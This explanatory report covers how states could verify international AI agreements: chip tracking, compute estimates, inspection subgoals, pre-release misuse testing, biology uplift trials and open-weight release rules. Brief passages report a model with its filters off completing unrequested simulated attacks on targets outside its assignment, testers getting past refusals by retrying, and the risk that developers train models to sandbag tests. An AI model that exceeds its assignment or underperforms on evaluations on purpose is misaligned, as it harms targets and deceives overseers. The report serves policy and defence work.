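# What an international AI agreement should check when its aim is to prevent misuse, loss of control or a race

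## The aims of an AI agreement and the layers it could check

An international AI agreement is a deal between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, may build or use artificial intelligence. Verification means finding out whether the other parties are keeping to it. In terms borrowed from computer security, the *prover* is the party that shows it is complying, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. When two rival states make a deal, each usually has to be both.

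Rivals have good reason to want checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, points out that a state which holds back alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the danger from everybody else's systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other. The Cold War offers a hopeful precedent, since new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

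A verifier needs to make quite different inspections for different goals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to its longer paper on the subject, covers three example goals: tracking where AI chips are, making sure that those chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. No state will open everything to a rival, since the evidence that reassures the rival may also reveal things the state wants to keep secret.

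### From chip supply to use

AI development has seven layers, which roughly follow the order in which a model is created, and an agreement could check any of them.

*Chip supply* is the making and selling of AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for modern AI. Very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts one maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits (ASML), three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and one company, TSMC, that makes almost all advanced logic chips. An inspector at this layer would track new chips from the factory onward.

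*Chip stock* is all the chips that have already been made. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million and report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a company that owns them. They expect that further research would still leave about a million with no known owner. The total is probably in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which fits a total of about 20 million. Some companies mostly use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

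A *data centre* is the building or campus that gives the chips power and cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

In a *training run*, a large group of chips works for weeks or months on one job, adjusting the numbers inside a model until its output fits the training data. The final numbers are the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They can also train it a little further, which may remove the original developer's safeguards.

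*Deployment* means making the model available through a website, a connection for other software, or a file that anyone can download. *Use* is what people do with it. Engineers call running a finished model inference, to distinguish it from training. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model in tests and research, before any release or without one. It can go on for months without outsiders knowing that the model exists.

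Deployment and use need separate names because some rules make sense only at the point of use. Harack and colleagues give the example of hacking. A security professional testing a company's defences and a criminal breaking in may ask a model exactly the same question. The model cannot distinguish them without information about who is asking, and no rule about how developers train it could change that.

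Training and inference also run on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development and half to serve its products. An inspector therefore can't tell from the number of chips in a building whether they are training a new model or serving customers.

### Measuring training runs and weights

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run measures its size, while FLOP *per second* measures speed. To count H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares each chip's specified speed for 8-bit numbers with that of the H100, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second. (Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, so chips can process them quickly.) Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two thirds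 of an H100. The conversion uses only this speed, and Epoch AI cautions that chips differ in their strengths and weaknesses.

The datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) gives a different figure for the same chip, 3,958 trillion. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high, according to another edition of the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024).

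No chip keeps up its peak speed for months, because it has to wait for data and for its neighbours. Half the 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ is a reasonable working figure, which makes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100. The size of a run is then easy to work out:

training FLOP ≈ number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × seconds

Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The same chips would reach the lowest ceiling in 28 hours and the highest in a little more than three years.

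The working speed is a rough estimate. An H100 peaks at only about 10¹⁵ operations per second when training uses more precise 16-bit numbers, so the calculation is too generous for developers who train that way, perhaps by a factor of two or more. An error of that size is tolerable when the proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

Weights are tiny compared with all of this. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), at one byte each, fills 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. In estimating the cost of storing data for inspectors, Baker and colleagues quote $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, which could hold two copies of the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, though running the model in practice takes some extra memory for the text being processed.

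Running the model takes little computation. In the same calculation, Baker and colleagues allow two operations per parameter for each unit of text the model processes. For a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter, processing a million units takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one forty-millionth of the 100-day run above. Making a model therefore requires an industrial effort, but the finished model can be stored on a pocket-sized device and run on a couple of servers.

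### Misuse, loss of control and a race

An agreement might exist to prevent any of three harms, and each has its own chain of events.

Misuse begins with a person or group that wants to do damage. They get access to a capable model, use it for help they could not easily find elsewhere, and carry out the attack. Baker and colleagues have biological and cyber attacks in mind. An agreement can stop this by keeping the dangerous ability out of models, keeping such people from getting access, or catching their requests for help.

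Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A developer trains a highly capable system and puts it to work, perhaps only internally, with access to computers and other resources. The system pursues something its operators did not intend, and they find that they cannot correct or stop it. This could be prevented at earlier points, by not starting the training run, securing the weights, or restricting what the developer may do with the model internally. A check at public release could come too late, because all of this can happen before release.

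The danger in a race comes from how governments react to one another. When one government believes that its rival's AI programme is pulling ahead, it speeds up its own and spends less time on safety, and the rival notices and does the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns of an "AI arms race" and of strategic instability that could bring major powers into more direct confrontation. An agreement can interrupt this cycle by limiting each side's build-up. Making the build-up visible can also help, because neither side then has to plan for the worst case.

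The harms feed each other, of course. A government in a race has less patience for the tests that would catch a dangerous model.

A layer's *capability relevance* is how much it matters to an aim. The working definition has two parts: how much a verifier can learn about the harm from facts about the layer, and how far limiting the layer would prevent the harm. A layer can be strong on one part and weak on the other. Harack and colleagues observe that a data centre's total power use reveals very little about what it is computing, yet cutting the power would certainly stop it. A safety test on a finished model is highly informative but prevents nothing until somebody acts on the result.

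The value of counting chips depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim is to prevent a race, a count of a rival's chips measures something close to what governments fear, because the stock limits how large a training run the rival can start and how many copies of a model it can run at once. A cap on the stock therefore limits the race directly. The same count is almost worthless if the aim is to stop a terrorist group from using an existing model to design a pathogen. The group needs only about 13 of the world's roughly 20 million chips, so a treaty that halved the stock would still leave it plenty. Reducing the stock would have some bearing on misuse by slowing the arrival of dangerous models, but a chip count doesn't show what a given model will do for a given customer.

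Harack and colleagues think that limits on the early layers can shape the whole industry more strongly than limits on later layers, but that they are too blunt to solve every problem.

### Why chips are easier to observe than algorithms

A relevant layer is useful to a verifier only if the verifier can find out the facts about it. *Observability* is how reliably another state can establish those facts, with or without the owner's cooperation. Cooperation makes a large difference, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much of it they need. National technical means need little or no access to the suspected country, access-dependent methods need its permission, and hardware-dependent methods need rules about the chips themselves.

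Baker and colleagues compare the main resources that go into AI by their specialisation and physical footprint. A highly specialised resource serves large-scale AI and little else, so an inspector can leave unrelated activity alone.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
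| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips are both specialised for AI and hard to hide. Algorithms are about as specialised, but they are files, so they are easy to hide. Power stations are easy to spot, but the grid supplies everyone, so it is difficult to trace electricity to all its uses. Large AI sites often have their own substations, which helps. Researchers divide their time between projects, and many other people can learn their skills. Water use is a poor guide because some data centres evaporate a lot of water while others use electric chillers instead.

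These entries are qualitative judgements by the paper's five authors and aren't based on measurements. They cover only what goes into a model, so they leave out weights. On the same two tests, weights would rate much like algorithms, as specific to AI and with almost no footprint. The small footprint is a problem for any aim that depends on knowing who has the weights.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also prefers computing power. In its brief, it reasons that computing power is detectable and countable and that governments can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced chips. The brief is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Baker, Harack and several of their co-authors took part in the expert roundtable behind it.

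The advantage of checking chips comes from their physical size, so it shrinks as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how sites of different sizes would look in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but stands out because its cooling equipment normally belongs to a much bigger building. With 1,000, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container. They cite one test in which a program for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

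That is a single study with a handful of small sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. Data centres would be harder to find if a state hid them on purpose, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. At the working speed above, 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough for the 100-day run of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a verifier who has found the building can't tell a training run from ordinary customer traffic from outside. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about what chips compute, and that the prover has to take part.

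### Four things a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues propose that the prover confidentially declare which large groups of chips it owns and what it did with them. Because the declarations would include model weights and training data, they want special hardware to run the checks and release little beyond a verdict. They split verification into four subgoals, building on a scheme the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete.

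- 1A: the declared models and outputs are what the prover says they are.
- 1B: those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing result on a safety test.
- 2A: the declarations account for all large-scale computing in the known data centres.
- 2B: the prover has no hidden large data centre, and no large collection of chips scattered over many places.

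Suppose a state declares one site with 10,000 H100s and reports that the site trained one model for 50 days and stood idle for another 50. The state could cheat by handing over a weaker model than the one it trained (1A). It could report honestly on a model that breaks the rules and hope that nobody tests it properly (1B). It could use the "idle" 50 days to train a second model, a run of about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2A), or it could have another, undeclared site (2B). If the verifier can exclude all four, it follows logically that every large use of AI chips complies.

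A regime is also only about as good as its worst check, because a state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If three of the checks would each catch 95% of violations and the search for hidden sites would catch 40%, the regime's chance of catching such a state is about 40%. Baker and colleagues mention an exception, in which a state might commit several violations that are each too small to count at their own subgoal but add up to a large one. They suggest setting a lower threshold for each subgoal, for instance half the level that the agreement as a whole treats as large.

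Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Technical research doesn't always address this search. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper that adopts the four subgoals, proposes a gateway device to capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. The design serves 1A and 2A and supplies evidence for 1B, but the paper does not cover 2B. Some narrower rules need only some of the subgoals, and a cap on the chips a state may own would need only 2B.

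The scheme also covers only large-scale computing, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months, because checking anything smaller would bring inspectors into ordinary offices and perhaps people's homes. They concede that it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. This limit hardly matters for a race, and a very large training run is well above it. But an attacker with a copy of the weights and 13 chips is far below it, and could operate even if all four subgoals were fully met.

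## Preventing misuse by testing models before wide release

Most people use a powerful model through a company's data centre rather than from their own copy of its weights, so an agreement can regulate access to the model there. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test each new frontier model (one close to the most capable of its time) for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before deploying the model widely.

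The rule leaves training and internal use alone. It applies at the point where thousands or millions of strangers get access.

### The same model can be harmless or dangerous

How much harm a model does depends on who can use it and which filters restrict their access to its full abilities.

A developer can release a model widely while limiting its most dangerous abilities to a few users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had just classed the model as "Critical" for cyber attacks, the highest level in its own safety framework. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Presumably both groups use the same weights, and the testers are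 on a list of people exempt from the filters.

A test result therefore means little unless the inspector knows what settings were used. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. This result tells an inspector something about what the weights can do, but nothing about what a customer could get the model to do through the public service. If the inspector tested only the public service, they wouldn't learn what the weights can do without the filters.

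China already regulates at this layer. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to organisations that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt those that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company can switch off a service without deleting the model behind it. Shortly before newer rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that both companies were going to switch the feature off.

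A regulator can easily see when duties triggered by public release begin, because providers have to advertise a public service. Public release is also roughly the right time for duties meant to prevent misuse by members of the public. But a model that a company or ministry uses only internally never triggers them. The rules are also domestic, so Chinese authorities can enforce them without having to convince the US government that they have done so.

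### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose a company declares that its model passed the tests and that the company now serves it to the public with filters in place. A foreign government that doubts the declaration would need to establish four facts.

The company must be running the model it declares, which falls under subgoal 1A, the accuracy of declarations. Customers see only text, so they could easily get answers from a different model without noticing. To check this, the company could store requests and answers. The verifier would then rerun a random sample of the requests through the declared model, on computers that both sides trust, and compare the answers.

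Such re-runs are difficult because the same model can answer the same request in different ways. Baker and colleagues list the causes and some fixes. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the company has to record the "seed", the starting number for the model's random choices. Some models send work to different parts of their network depending on which other requests arrive at the same moment, so the verifier has to repeat the whole batch. Rounding errors also vary with the order in which chips add numbers, but converting the calculation to whole numbers removes most of that problem.

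If the re-runs are exact and the stored records are complete, a verifier can detect large-scale fraud by re-running a small sample of answers. Suppose one answer in a hundred came from an undeclared model. A random sample of 300 answers would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one from that model. If the undeclared model produced only one answer in a million, the verifier would need to re-run about 3 million answers for the same chance.

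The deployed model must also be the one that the developer tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running the model in a protected area of the chip during both testing and deployment, and confirming that the code and weights are identical. This technique, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of it with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-equipped state.

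Even an honest developer changes its models after release, and then the weights no longer match those that were tested. An agreement would have to specify how large a change requires a new test. Baker and colleagues suggest retesting at regular intervals, which negotiators could measure by added training computation or by scores on standard tests.

Third, the safeguards must be running and must work. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes the safeguards Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4, in which automatic systems read requests and answers and can block dangerous information. Because such filters act on input and output text, an agreement can define them as rules about that text. A verifier could confirm from sampled records that the filter processed each request (1A), and send forbidden requests to see whether the filter blocks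 them (1B).

The second check matters because a filter can be running and still stop very little. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little experience of complex biology access to leading models of 2025. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

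Finally, the verifier has to rule out any other large deployment. An untested model might run on chips that the company has declared for another purpose (subgoal 2A) or at an undeclared site (2B).

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing the public product as a customer isn't enough. First, inspectors would miss private deployments, such as a large disinformation operation, a model that a state uses for cyber attacks, or unsafe research. Second, a dishonest company might recognise inspectors by their questions or internet address and send them to a safer model, although recognising them may be difficult. Third, inspectors can learn little about a model's history from its answers. If it gives dangerous help, they can't tell whether its safeguards were always weak or whether somebody removed them through training.

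The release rule therefore needs all four subgoals, though not in full. For rules that only forbid certain deployments, Baker and colleagues think the verifier can establish how much computing goes into deployment and examine only that part, so it wouldn't need to check the details of each training run. This is much less intrusive, but it depends heavily on the "training" label being accurate, since a company could serve an untested model from chips it claims are training another.

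None of this is ready for use between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed now would have to rely on whistleblowers and staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready. These methods should work better for a service with millions of users than for a small secret one, because more employees have to know about it.

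### Private users, secret programmes and small operations

The sampled records contain what people typed, some of which will be medical and some of which may be classified. Baker and colleagues note that keeping these records for inspectors could conflict with data-protection law, and that some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. They estimate that storing the data for a month would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

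They suggest several ways to keep less, or to keep it more safely:

- Companies could delete records after a few days unless a check had turned up a discrepancy.
- Large customers could hold their own records and hand them over on request.
- Records could stay encrypted in the customer's own country.
- The developer could send the verifier a short code computed from each record. The verifier would pick codes at random, without knowing what they stand for, and the developer would store only the matching records.
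- Small customers could simply state that their use complied with the rules, with identity checks on a sample of them.

The last of these works much better against a company running an untested model for millions of people than against a person seeking help with a pathogen. The company would need an implausible number of small customers to lie for it, but the person is a small customer and would lie. Random samples have a similar limit, as the one-in-a-million case showed. They can establish that a company is serving the right model behind the right filters, but the filters themselves have to catch the rare dangerous request, because they check every request.

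Secret use by states is harder to deal with. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a future treaty may have to cover even this use. Confidential computing could hide the prompts from inspectors, but a government would still have to admit that the deployment exists.

Governments may also misuse models. A Greek article on enikos.gr about *New York Times* reporting describes requests about pathogens that reached Anthropic's models from abroad and seemed to come from state laboratories. Anthropic could notice them because they passed through its own service. A state that runs its own model leaves no such record with a foreign company, so a check on customers would never find that deployment.

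Small-scale use mostly falls outside the scheme. Sensors that measure a data centre's electricity would miss it, because a small deployment's power use can fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers are also unlikely, because so few people need to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks built into chips, or into the links between them, might detect such use. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips can read them. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. Neither approach works once the weights are public.

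Governments can cover part of the gap with measures other than monitoring AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND argues no single safeguard will stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends combining limits on access, screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

### How much a model helps an attacker

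This effort makes sense only if access to a model makes an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with using the internet alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for uplift in the real world as mixed.

The most demanding test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. From June to August 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus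 from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. With models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and without them 5 of 76 did (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Model users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success.

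So the trial probably rules out an enormous effect of those models on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But a real attacker might be better at using models than students with four hours of training. The paper warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

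How far the finding applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by doing it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is consistent with this. If this were the whole explanation, a more capable model wouldn't change the result much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In their November 2026 comparison, a mid-2025 model chose the wrong DNA fragments for a task and a 2026 model chose the right ones.

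That makes the 2025 result less reassuring than it looked, though better advice doesn't ensure that someone can complete an experiment. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

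Models help far more with work at a computer than with laboratory tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with the internet alone. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with a comparison group, though this comparison favors the novices a little because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was small, with 57 participants, but the lower end of its range for the gain in accuracy is 2.63 times, just above the top of the range for the laboratory tasks.

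Attack-planning exercises test more than a quiz does, but less than laboratory work. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, according to Último Segundo. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic had found no benefit from using AI for basic laboratory procedures.

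Most of this research concerns novices, who may not be the users of greatest concern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, can increasingly run some biological design work from start to finish. Experts could use them to try far more designs than before.

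No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have reported results by November 2026. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr. That is a fair reading of the laboratory evidence, but this evidence is more than a year behind the models, so it supports testing each new model rather than assuming it won't help novices.

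### From a trial to a release decision

An international rule also needs a pass mark. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to set it. The team, mostly from Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

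By that standard, the model gave material help only with radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the thresholds. This is the cycle that Baker and colleagues have in mind, but here the company was checking its own work.

A foreign government might not accept the pass mark. For chemical attacks, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science, and under the study's criteria that did not count as material. Another state could reasonably disagree. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the grades are predictions about plans that nobody carried out. Negotiators would have to settle these questions before anyone saw a result, or each side would argue for the interpretation that let its own models pass.

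They would also have to choose between realistic tests and quick ones. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, during which two new models came out, and the results appeared six months later. Few developers would hold back a product for that long. Standard questions take far less time. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for instance, introduces 100 tasks in interpreting routine laboratory data. But Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between models' high scores on such tests and how much they helped beginners in the laboratory. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on tests deliberately, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem in evaluation.

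An agreement could combine the two by using quick tests for every release and slower trials for models that come near the limit. The quick tests would then need regular comparison with fresh laboratory results, and hardly any exist at present. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

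In Reflection's planning trial for its Beam model, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can already download. This comparison measures what Beam adds to the help already available. That is sensible for judging a single release, but it could fail badly as the basis for a treaty. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more helpful than the last public one, every model can pass while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI, would avoid that, but it would also stop developers from releasing models that add nothing to what an attacker can already get.

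## Preventing misuse when model weights are public

The checks on a hosted service all rely on a company that runs the model and sees every request. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an *open-weight* model, people can run it without that company. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese developers and included DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the summer and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August.

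### What a developer gives up by publishing

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently loses by making a model's weights public: the ability to watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. These all require control over access, which a developer has when it hosts the model itself. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

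V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers at AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Kimi K3 never refused when British and American government testers asked it to develop attacks on software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These models are too large to run on a laptop. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article. At one byte each, they need the memory of about ten H100s. A small company or a criminal group could rent that many. Attackers can also pay a hosting firm to run the model for them. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack, in which the model processes 100 million units of text, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attack costs about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison.

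Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### Checking the decision to publish

The last chance for an agreement against misuse to stop a dangerous model is when the developer decides whether to publish its weights. Other states can easily see that a developer has published weights, because the developer wants people to download them.

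Checking a published model is also easier than checking a hosted one. Inspectors can compare the public file with the one they tested (subgoal 1A) instead of re-running sampled answers, and they can run any further tests on their own computers (1B). The developer has no secrets left in the weights to protect. Inspectors also don't need to search for hidden data centres, because a hidden copy isn't a publication. However, a developer could still pass the weights privately to a friendly state or a criminal group.

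But a check after publication can't undo the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies kept circulating.

An agreement would have to require developers to give notice, have the model tested and wait before publishing its weights. The verifier would depend on the developer to hand over the weights or let inspectors test them in a protected environment. If a developer skipped the test, other states would find out on the day of release. They could then punish the company but not recall the model.

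Z.ai came close to this procedure voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then made its own decision to publish the weights.

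DeepSeek now has a written policy, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes. The company rates each model separately for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model.
- If the model matches or exceeds that one, staff must analyse it further, reduce the risks and obtain approval.
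- If the model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek withholds the weights unless it has documented evidence that the model stays a sufficient distance below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek must also test these models without the safeguards of its online service, since people who download them won't have those safeguards. That is the right version to test, and a treaty could copy the requirement. The tiers would be harder to copy, because DeepSeek judges its own models and because each stronger model it publishes from the middle tier can become the reference for the lowest one. That raises the baseline, as would also happen with Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3.

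The Chinese government may start requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models, under restrictions that two ministries proposed in October 2026. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives a slightly different account of how these criteria combine, and reports that open-source exports could get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

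The two size thresholds would be poor proxies for danger. GLM-5.2 has well under half the parameters needed to reach the two-trillion threshold, yet CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the computing threshold. Of the three thresholds, only the leaderboard ranking could cover either model, and a general leaderboard might miss a specialised skill such as hacking.

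### How far open models trail closed ones

A rule about publication matters more if open models are nearly as capable as closed ones. AISI used two methods to measure the gap in cyber abilities between closed models and two open ones, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. It first gave the open models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for at least ten years of experience.

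AISI then had the models attack simulated networks on their own. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For each kind of test, AISI looked for closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best models in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. In October, it published a figure for GLM-5.3 from a separate index of cyber abilities.

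| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

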